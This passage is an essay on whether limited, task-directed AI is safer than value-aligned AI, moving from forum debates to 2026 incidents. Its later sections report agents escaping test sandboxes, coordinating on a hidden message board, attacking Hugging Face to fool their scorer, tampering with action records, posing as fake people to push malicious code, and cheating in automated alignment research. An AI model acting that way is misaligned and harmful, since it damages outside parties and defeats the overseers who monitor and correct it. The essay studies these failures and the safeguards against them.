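The comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) contain a direct challenge to the claim that limited systems are easier to align. Bensinger compared two levels of success. With "strawberry alignment", people can safely have an AGI carry out a task such as putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The task would require extraordinary biotechnology but relatively little knowledge of what people value. With "CEV alignment", people can safely have an AGI pursue coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. Yudkowsky proposed CEV as the goal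 for a sovereign.

Bensinger thought strawberry alignment was far easier. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, suspected it might be harder. She thinks "the utility function of a given agent" is a natural concept that probably has a short mathematical definition. She doesn't think this is true of "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects", because defining "undesirable" would take an enormous amount of detail.

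For example, the instruction "Do what this letter asks" is short, however long the letter is. If designers could define "what these agents want" equally briefly, the AI could work out the details itself. But "Don't do anything undesirable" doesn't tell the AI where to find those details.

Yudkowsky said that if people had a utility function and knew what it was, they wouldn't need coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Developers would have to work out what people want in situations nobody has faced, using data from weaker and safer systems. They would also have no reliable way to check the answer, because a very intelligent AI could fool the people who rate its behaviour, or kill them.

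Kosoy proposed that the AI look at which programs the physical universe was running before anyone switched the AI on. Some of those programs are agents, including the people who could have stopped it from being switched on, and the AI would infer what these agents want from their programs. It would gain nothing by deceiving or killing anyone, since that can't change the past.

In theory, this is a clever answer to the worry about fooled raters. But it assumes that people have at least roughly well-defined utility functions, which is doubtful if their preferences have gaps like the one between the violin and the camera. Also, even if mathematicians can state a goal briefly, nobody knows how to make a neural network adopt it.

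John Wentworth raised a different objection, which is that limiting a system already requires information about values. To define "limited impact", a designer has to say which changes people care about. To make a system accept correction, the designer has to say what in the world it should accept correction from. People also want their AI to be correctable, so an AI that pursued what people want would be correctable to some degree anyway. Wentworth concluded that values seem both necessary and sufficient, while limits are neither.

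Bensinger answered that designers might need less information about values if they could limit what a system thinks about, for example to one small volume of space. He didn't know how to do this, and he accepted that describing what the system should build there would still involve some values.

Wentworth is right that setting limits requires some knowledge of values, but Yudkowsky claimed only that a limited system needs less of it. A system that has to report large effects to its users needs a rough idea of what counts as large, while a sovereign has to know whether each effect is good, because nobody will check.

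The two sides also disagreed about near misses. Bensinger thought a rushed attempt at CEV that was 95% correct would be far more dangerous than a 95% correct strawberry system, because it might cause suffering on an enormous scale. Kosoy considered such outcomes unlikely, and Bensinger explained that he meant a small chance of something terrible. Wentworth pointed out that the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. An estimate of human values that is 5% off everywhere would do reasonably well, but one that is wildly off in 5% of cases would not, especially if it is too high in those cases.

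Suppose an AI compares 100 possible futures and scores 95 of them correctly, between 0 and 10. It mistakenly gives the other five, which are all horrible, a score of 1,000. A maximiser, which picks the highest-scoring future, will choose one of those five, so disaster is certain even though 95% of the scores are correct.

### Bensinger's argument from time

Bensinger then conceded that task-directed AI might be harder than CEV in principle. But he didn't think anyone could get CEV working with the first AGI systems, within a few months or years of learning how to build them. He considered limited systems a gamble too, but one that might realistically succeed in that time.

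This could be true even if Kosoy is right. Suppose that after thirty years of work, a CEV project would have a 40% chance of success and a limited system only 30%. With two years of work, the chances might be 1% for CEV and 10% for the limited system. These figures are made up for illustration.

Kosoy answered that the two years needn't be the only time available. She hoped researchers would make a lot of progress on alignment before anyone could build AGI, by assuming that algorithms with certain properties exist and working out how to build an aligned system from them. Developers could then apply the results when they built AGI. She admitted that this might fail if AGI came from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, because researchers might not understand a network well enough to see where the theory applies. So far, neural networks have become more capable much faster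 than anyone has learned to explain them mathematically, which supports Bensinger's position.

Mitchell Porter, another participant, also wanted people to work on CEV immediately, and expected AI to speed up the theoretical work. Bensinger agreed that AI could help, but only once people could trust its output, and he was not reassured by an unaligned system's ability to write plausible arguments about ethics. He thought that full alignment would take decades of experience with working AGI, since early versions are bound to have faults.

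He added that using a limited system first doesn't oblige anyone to wait. People can go on to CEV immediately if it turns out to be easy, or take their time if it turns out to be hard. This is a better argument than any estimate of which target is easier, but it assumes that the limited system can secure the extra time.

### Asking people or predicting their answers

If a system is safer because it asks people questions, its safety depends on people having time to answer. Paul Christiano objected on Arbital that people can't take part in every longer-term decision. His objection is stronger if people need advice from other AI systems to decide, because those systems would need decisions from people too. If each decision requires advice from ten systems, and each system needs a decision from a person, one decision leads to more than 1,000 others within three rounds.

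His alternative was to take a genie that is safe when people are involved and have it usually predict their answers instead of asking them. He claimed that this "pseudo-genie" could cause a catastrophe only if it made a wrong prediction or if the original genie would have caused one. He also expected most wrong predictions to be harmless. An AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of people to predict that they won't give instructions that lead to their own deaths.

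Yudkowsky largely accepted the claim about the pseudo-genie but doubted that its predictions would be good enough. He imagined ten barrels that a person can see into but an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person calls out "red" for each. The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, but it contains white balls. The person would consider this an obvious mistake, although the AI had no evidence that this barrel was different.

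Small omissions could also add up. Suppose a person would raise an important objection in one round out of every hundred. The most likely response in each round is not to raise it, so the objection never comes up if an AI always acts on the most likely response. If the rounds are independent, a real person would have about a 63% chance of raising it at least once in 100 rounds.

An AI could avoid this mistake by picking responses at random in proportion to their probability, so that the objection came up about as often as it should. That wouldn't help with the tenth barrel, and neither would having the AI ask a person whenever it is unsure, because it isn't unsure about that barrel.

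Yudkowsky also thought that a limited system could manage with much less prediction. A system asked for a burrito should avoid needless side effects and report any large effects it expects, but it doesn't have to predict what people would think about the long-term influence of AI-made burritos on society. Christiano replied that a system must be good at predicting its user to carry out instructions well, and he saw little hope of defining harm without relying on what the user would call harmful.

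Language models have since made Christiano's side more plausible. They learn from human text and are often good at working out what someone means by a vague request. But the disagreement was mostly about rare and unfamiliar cases, where a wrong guess does the most damage and past text helps least.

### A task large enough to matter

For MIRI, "something important" meant a pivotal act, a single achievement large enough to end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky thought that in the best case there would be between three months and two years in which only a few groups had AGI. During that time, one of them would have to use it to stop everyone else from destroying the world. His standard example is an AI that builds tiny self-replicating machines and uses them to melt the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't recommend this, and that a better act exists but would be just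 as unacceptable politically.

Yudkowsky advises choosing the act that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan looks less risky in the ordinary sense. For example, the AI might normally search for strategies within only one field and need its operators' approval for any search that covered every field.

Pivotal acts don't fit easily with the idea of a bounded task. Melting GPUs is a job that can end, but preventing anyone from ever building dangerous AI is an ongoing one. Porter noted that destroying one kind of hardware wouldn't work for long, because people can do the same computation in other ways. Someone would have to keep watch, and an AI that did this would be close to a sovereign. In MIRI's version, the AI only develops the technology and people decide how to use it, which keeps the AI's tasks bounded but gives those people enormous power.

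Arbital points out that such power tempts the makers of a sovereign mainly while they are building it, but tempts the users of a task-directed AGI for as long as they use it. Porter thought that any group in this position would become a kind of world government and would want to use its AI for purposes unrelated to preventing disasters. He doubted that such an arrangement could be stable.

Bensinger agreed that the risks were serious, but he argued that people who rush to build a sovereign are also taking control of the world's future, and with less time to decide what to do with it. He said AGI would provide more than enough resources for everyone, so the group that had it would gain little by being greedy. The group could also debate the next step with the rest of the world before doing anything irreversible. He added that he hadn't heard a plausible plan for humanity that did nothing about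 the spread of AGI.

The comparison with a rushed sovereign is fair. The point about resources is weaker, since people also seek power for status, revenge or ideology, which abundance doesn't satisfy. Bensinger ultimately relied on the right people being in charge. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* describes the conditions MIRI had in mind, including leaders who all understand the danger, managers who can't interfere if the technical staff need to abandon the project, and enough moral humility not to act on every idea that sounds good. These conditions are demanding, and limiting the AI doesn't make them easier to meet.

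### Alignment research as a bounded job

A limited system might also help by doing research that makes later systems safer, and such work has already begun. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces faults in language models, such as flattery and political bias, with very little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went considerably further in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the main agents they tested were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

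They chose ten common failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, and for each failure they chose a small language model that showed it. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agent started again with its notes but no other memory of the previous round.

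For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model was honest 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 30 of the 40 missing points, for a score of 0.75. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results using a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root. With two tests, results of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. If a method gained nothing on one test, its total was zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving only one result. They also couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the program rejected any method that clearly made the small model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

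The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the humans closed 20%.

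The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people got one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck in the scoring pushes it up. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. Even if the people's ideas were better on average, the agents could try many more ideas.

This shows that AI can do useful safety work in bounded jobs, but it is much weaker evidence that *limited systems* can. Although the agents had a deadline, a fixed amount of computing power and a program that checked their code, they ran on one of the most capable general models of the time, which was free to plan and experiment within those limits.

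The agents' goal wasn't a true task either, since they were trying to get the highest score possible. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded them. Some agents made training data that imitated the tests, some hid a step that broke the rules, and some resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score. Resubmitting is what one would expect from a maximiser with a noisy score, but an agent that only had to close 80% of the gap would have had no reason to do it once it had succeeded.

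Such work is also far from a pivotal act. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that already had public tests, and no such tests exist for the hardest parts of alignment.

### Whether the lessons carry over

If people learn to use limited systems well, they have to apply what they have learned to systems with more agency. Bensinger described this as a ratchet, in which each improvement in alignment lets people safely use more capable AI, which helps them improve alignment further.

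In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. They explain how people could end up confident in a dangerous system even if the first generation is safe and the AI isn't trying to sabotage the work.

Researchers can't put a very capable AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and judge how far the results apply.

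Combining the evidence from several tests is also difficult. If five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system and they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they share a mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Using AI systems as researchers may make this worse, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and training them to satisfy human reviewers doesn't remove the mistakes that reviewers miss.

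Most sciences correct such errors sooner or later. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because somebody might deploy a dangerous system before they correct the error.

They have shown only that the ratchet could slip. The results of Chen and colleagues are mildly encouraging, since methods found on small models also worked on larger ones. In an early test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After only about 2,400 examples, the unfinished model came close to the finished model's scores on the same ten failures. But all of these results concern failures that people already know how to measure, where Bowkis and colleagues expect the least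 trouble.

More agency can also bring problems that a limited system doesn't have. Researchers can't learn how self-modelling goes wrong by studying a system with no model of itself. Similarly, studying single systems may not reveal problems that arise when several work together. In a study that Anthropic summarises on its research blog, teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

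*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* attributes to Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth the view that capabilities will jump sharply when AGI arrives and that people will have only one chance to get it right. According to the paper, Christiano and the staff of the major AI companies don't share this view. If capabilities do jump this way, people will learn little about AGI from practice with earlier systems.

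Yudkowsky can expect such a jump and still recommend limited systems because the limited system he has in mind is itself an AGI, which would come after the jump. The practice Bensinger wanted would be with systems of that sort, so years of experience with today's coding agents may provide little of it.

Theory could be most useful when developers remove a limit and have to decide which lessons from earlier systems to trust. If they know why a method worked on the last system, they can check whether the same conditions hold for the next one instead of hoping that it will work again. This is probably the best reason to combine Bensinger's two recommendations.

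### Whether developers will wait

Suppose a project has a six-month lead over its rivals and needs an extra year to make its system limited and reliable. Its rivals will have an unrestricted system six months before it finishes, so one careful developer can't make the fourth premise true.

MIRI's answer was the pivotal act, in which a limited system would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, so that a pause wouldn't require anyone to agree to wait. Bensinger thought it overwhelmingly likely that there would be several years in which people could build AGI but not fully align it, so the pause would have to last a long time.

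Without a pivotal act, waiting depends on restraint by companies and governments, and Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools is a reason to doubt that this restraint will last. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* adds less commercial motives, such as the fascination and prestige of building a self-aware system, and predicts that once a tool is clever enough to operate itself, somebody will tell it to. According to the essay, people would also probably be unwilling to carry out a pivotal act, particularly if AI improves gradually and several countries have similar AI capabilities. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese project, for example, it could lead to nuclear war.

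The premises about usefulness and waiting are closely linked. The more a limited system can achieve, the less its developers depend on others being willing to wait, but the more dangerous it is in the wrong hands. Automated alignment research is among the safer uses. It might make a sovereign less likely to be badly aligned, though it doesn't stop anyone from building one.

### Following instructions, and avoiding large goals

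Some later proposals keep only part of this argument. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* expects developers to build full agents soon, with self-awareness and continuous learning, and proposes limiting only the agents' goals. An agent's central goal would be to follow its users' instructions as they intended them, and to check with them before doing anything important.

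A limited system would act like a good employee. If her boss asks her to increase sales of one product, she won't do it by ruining the sales of another. Even if she is sure that the boss secretly wants a holiday, she won't arrange one without asking. The AI would have to learn what people *mean*, but not everything they value. By the essay's estimate, language models already understand what people mean more than 90% of the time. Users could also order the AI to stop, tell the truth or explain how it would interpret a command, which would help them correct its faults as it became more capable.

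An AI with the goal of following instructions can still ask questions and needs less knowledge of human values, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, but it loses the advantage he got from goals that end. "Follow my instructions" is not a bounded task, because there may always be another instruction. The essay admits that an AI that took this goal to extremes might seize power to obey future commands more fully, or kill its user after the first command so that nothing could interrupt it. Staying ready for later instructions also conflicts with shutting down when told.

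The essay proposes that people notice and fix such problems while the AI is still too weak to do much harm. This works only if going from roughly human ability to far beyond it takes months or years. Even then, the proposal leaves all the power with whoever gives the instructions. According to the essay, people are quite likely to solve the technical problem and then fail at the political one. It recommends the approach over giving an AI human values directly, but adds that a complete pause would probably be wiser than either.

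Other people would limit the size of an AI's goals and worry less about whose goals they are. They call an AI "restrained" if it has no scope-sensitive goals, either as ends in themselves or as means to something else. A goal is scope-sensitive if the AI can always fulfil it further by controlling more of the world. Maximising profit is scope-sensitive, while finding a cure for one disease is not. In Ngo's terms, a restrained AI is low in scale.

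Unlike MIRI, advocates of restraint are motivated by the fear that any single set of values might come to control the future, even if those values belong to well-meaning people whose AI obeys them perfectly. They want to keep the limit permanently, whereas Bensinger and MIRI saw it as a stage on the way to a fully aligned sovereign. Advocates of restraint therefore don't need to know when to lift the limit, but it has to hold for as long as anyone can build AI.

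It is also hard to say which goals are small. Suppose one AI has to write a detailed plan for making as much money as possible, and a second AI has to carry out that plan. Each can finish its job, but together they pursue a goal with no limit. A goal of making exactly 10¹⁰⁰ dollars also has a definite end, but a restrained system should still refuse it.

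## Whether today's agents stay within their tasks

Today's commercial AI agents offer a partial test of whether small goals keep a capable system safe. People give them bounded jobs, such as repairing a program or looking for weaknesses in a network. In the summer of 2026, some agents doing jobs like these attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with the work.

These agents resemble Yudkowsky's task-directed AI in several ways. A person chooses the task and sets a limit on computing time, and the agent stops when it submits its work or reaches the limit. In a test, it usually starts with no memory of earlier runs.

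Developers train today's agents by reinforcement on long jobs, without MONA's step-by-step approval, so the agents learn to keep trying, invent their own intermediate steps and score as high as they can. They may work for hours or days with tools for writing and running programs. Their developers limit them mostly from outside, with instructions, filters that block dangerous actions, and sandboxes, which are computers cut off from whatever the agent shouldn't touch.

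Evidence from today's agents can therefore show whether a bounded task is enough to restrain a capable and persistent system, but not whether MIRI's "minimal" AGI would be safe, because nobody has built one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most informative case began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Under the instructions, retrieving the flag any other way would count as a failure. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

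Some of the agents found ways to leave each other messages on a shared company system and to get onto the internet. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR (a non-profit that tests AI systems) and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

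According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Wijk and colleagues had AI tools read the transcripts, including the private reasoning, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 of these agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' attempts. Stealing the answers was therefore usually not the main motive, though people had at first assumed it was. Most agents had several motives: 97 showed some interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or past attempts, 66 in gaining credentials or computing infrastructure generally, and 21 in helping other agents.

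Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, so they had little need of answers. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how an agent had got its flag. They hoped Hugging Face held clues about the scorer that would help them fool it. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have submitted its flag on the first day and got full marks.

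This motive is more worrying than theft because it resembles AIXI taking over its own reward button. An agent that wants to control its judge has a reason to falsify the evidence, whereas one that wants an answer can stop when it has one. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators had were interested in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to do so in small tests. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents meant to deceive the scorer and rarely thought about hiding anything from people.

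Many agents wrote in their transcripts that Hugging Face was outside their task, and the investigators found none that had concluded the attack was part of it. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts contradict Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the models hadn't known they were hacking. Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would have been social engineering. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did.

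These figures are rough. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol made mistakes, tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing, and was one of the models under investigation. The investigators didn't have time to check its classification of motives closely. They also couldn't run the research model themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation should cover both the role of training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

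The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and left out the instructions and controls of its commercial products, and it was not monitoring the agents' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses how much OpenAI had missed. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May.

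### Ten runs out of 122

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

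In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The two actions by Sol involved outside accounts and services that the task didn't require.

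Both of Sol's actions happened in a single run, so Sol strayed in one of its 35 runs (3%), while Mythos 5 strayed in nine of its 43 (21%). These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each model would stray on its own, because Mythos 5's nine runs were not independent decisions to break the rules. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, which left public notes and accounts that later agents found and reused.

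AISI had also made it easy for agents to stray from their tasks. It had allowed internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that the agent had to go beyond the task to solve it. Agents also strayed in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

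We can't infer from either incident how often agents stray in ordinary use. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and both groups of agents were doing work that consists of breaking into computers. An agent that updates a spreadsheet has less reason to consider that. On the other hand, other incidents may have gone unnoticed. AISI discovered its incident because an alarm detected unusual data leaving its systems, and an agent that strayed more quietly might not have set it off. For the Hugging Face attack, we don't know exactly how many agents OpenAI launched. The 1,200 on the board were 6% of the total if it launched 20,000, and 2% if it launched 60,000.

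### A bounded goal pursued too hard

The simplest explanation is that the agents had small goals and pursued them too hard. The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation well. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators think that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into by the intended route. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on such tasks, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

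These agents believed that they would fail if they stopped, so they are more like the company that has to be 95% sure of winning a contract than the broom that keeps pouring water into a full cauldron. The broom has almost certainly succeeded and keeps pouring to make success more certain. Milder optimisation alone might not have prevented the agents' attack, because they needed permission to fail.

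One agent did weigh the benefit of an extra action against the risk to its task. It had planned to interfere with the scorer when it submitted its work, but dropped the plan after estimating that interfering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and put its own task at a risk of perhaps more than 20%. It held back only because of this estimate, and by the same reasoning it would have gone ahead if interfering had been safer for it.

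Training probably made the problem worse. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools increasingly often as training went on. The training had then reinforced this behavior.

But the explanation doesn't cover everything that happened on the board. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the others, although they often believed they had little left to lose. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then decided that sacrificing itself was rational. An agent that cared only about its own flag would have had no reason to do this. OpenAI thinks the agents cooperated without authorisation because they had been trained to work in teams and kept doing so where nobody had asked for a team.

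As a result, the agents together pursued a larger goal than anyone had assigned. Each had to get one flag from one program, but as a group they were looking for a trick that would work on every program. New agents kept arriving with new tasks, so the group could always use more access and credentials. Many agents sought these without a clear idea of how they would help. This looks a lot like the pursuit of instrumental subgoals, even though each agent's individual goal was small.

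### Boundaries that agents misunderstood

Other agents may not have known where their task ended. The clearest example comes from Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. One target's made-up name was also the name of a real website, and a model attacked that site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

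This agent was doing what its instructions described, but the people who wrote them had the facts wrong. Making it less goal-directed would therefore have been the wrong remedy. Even a perfectly obedient genie would do damage if its user mistook a neighbour's house for a derelict one and told it to demolish it. Careful isolation would have helped, and so would an agent that noticed it was on a real website and stopped to ask.

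AISI's case is less clear. Its prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it didn't explain what they could use the internet for. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may see a fake identity as part of the exercise. Still, the agent that edited its posts after being challenged knew that its behaviour looked bad to somebody.

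Many agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope, so ignorance of the boundary can't explain it. But some were confused about who could change the boundary. In one transcript, an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because its user had not asked for this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Other agents that found exposed secrets or unauthorised access reported them on the board instead of to a person.

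Shared systems create a new difficulty for task-directed AI. In Bostrom's picture, a genie waits for its next command, and all its commands come from one source. An agent on a shared system reads messages from many sources and has to work out which of them can give it orders. If it gets this wrong, other agents may keep replacing its goal, even if each goal is bounded.

### Errors without a pattern

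The third possibility is that the agents weren't pursuing anything consistently and just went wrong in different ways. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a way to measure this. They run a model many times on the same problem and divide its error into two parts. Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. A model's incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

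incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose an AI has to set a room to 20 degrees. If it chooses 24 degrees every time, it is consistently wrong, as if its target were 24 degrees, and both the variance and the incoherence are zero. If it chooses 16 degrees half the time and 24 the other half, the average is right and the incoherence is 1. If it alternates between 18 and 26, the average is 2 degrees too high. Bias squared is then 4 and the variance is 16, so the incoherence is 16/(4 + 16), or 0.8.

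Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. This held across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several of them larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers expect that future failures will often look like industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

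If this is right, it is mildly good news for people who want limited systems, because an agent that can't stick to a plan for long is unlikely to carry out a takeover that requires one. It also weakens the hope that a bounded task will make an agent predictable, since agents get longer jobs every year and their failures vary most on long jobs.

Agents using the message board were often confused. They set off false alarms and apologised for them, overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause, and confidently predicted events that didn't happen. Several crashed their own runs. Most importantly, agents spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist.

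However, the measure compares separate runs, so it can rate an agent as incoherent even if the agent pursues a single goal throughout each run. Suppose each run scores 0 if the agent stays within its task and 1 if it strays, which happens with probability p. Bias squared is then p² and variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is 1 − p. For Mythos 5 in AISI's test, p was 0.21, so the measure would class 79% of the error as random, although the worst of it came from an agent that worked persistently towards one end. Any rare failure will look incoherent in this sense, however carefully the agent plans it.

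The same calculation gives the opposite result for Hugging Face. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for a while joined the attack, so the incoherence was below 0.1. The agents were copying one another, which makes this figure hard to compare with one from separate runs. Still, it suggests that the agents were systematically trying to get past the scorer and that their mistakes were about details. The first of the three explanations therefore fits this attack best. A misunderstood boundary explains Irregular's case, and AISI's probably involved some of both.

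### Putting the scope in writing

Developers have started to write down what an agent's task includes. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has had rules about this since 2025. Under these rules, an agent that works for a long time without supervision should have an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which subgoals the agent may pursue, what costs and side effects are acceptable, how the agent may deal with outsiders, and when it has to stop and ask. The scope should also include a time or condition at which the agent stops unless somebody renews its permission. A separate rule forbids models from adopting goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or collecting computing power and credentials.

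These rules are close to Arbital's definition of a task, with an added ban on the standard instrumental subgoals. They describe a limited system rather well, but getting models to follow them is difficult. The agents in ExploitGym also had a clear rule about which route to use, and they worked around it as they would any other obstacle to a passing score.

Rules do seem to help when combined with other measures. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into the surrounding infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding program that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this was due to the instructions alone. Such a reduction is also less reassuring when there are many agents. If one agent in 100 misbehaved before, a 100-fold reduction would still leave two in 20,000,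 and on the message board it took only one agent to get the others started.

OpenAI's new training also rewards agents that recognise a broken or impossible task and then ask for help or stop. This deals directly with the impossible tasks, because an agent that can earn credit by reporting failure has much less reason to cheat. Other exercises teach agents to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them, and to keep to their permissions when they find exposed passwords.

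The results so far are mixed. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that such results are limited because models may recognise that they are being tested, so both models may misbehave more often in real work.

Astra did worse in independent tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in simulations, Astra attempted attacks on the people who maintain open-source software. It invented false identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval. Socket also points out that OpenAI described these tests in its detailed safety document for Astra but left them out of the launch announcement.

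Both findings could be correct. Ordinary programming jobs usually have an honest solution that the agent can find, so it has little reason to cheat. Good behaviour on these jobs is weak evidence of how the same model will behave when it can't find an honest solution, as often happened in ExploitGym.

OpenAI has taken other precautions besides the new training. After the attack, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August 2026, it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It also began requiring that the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test.
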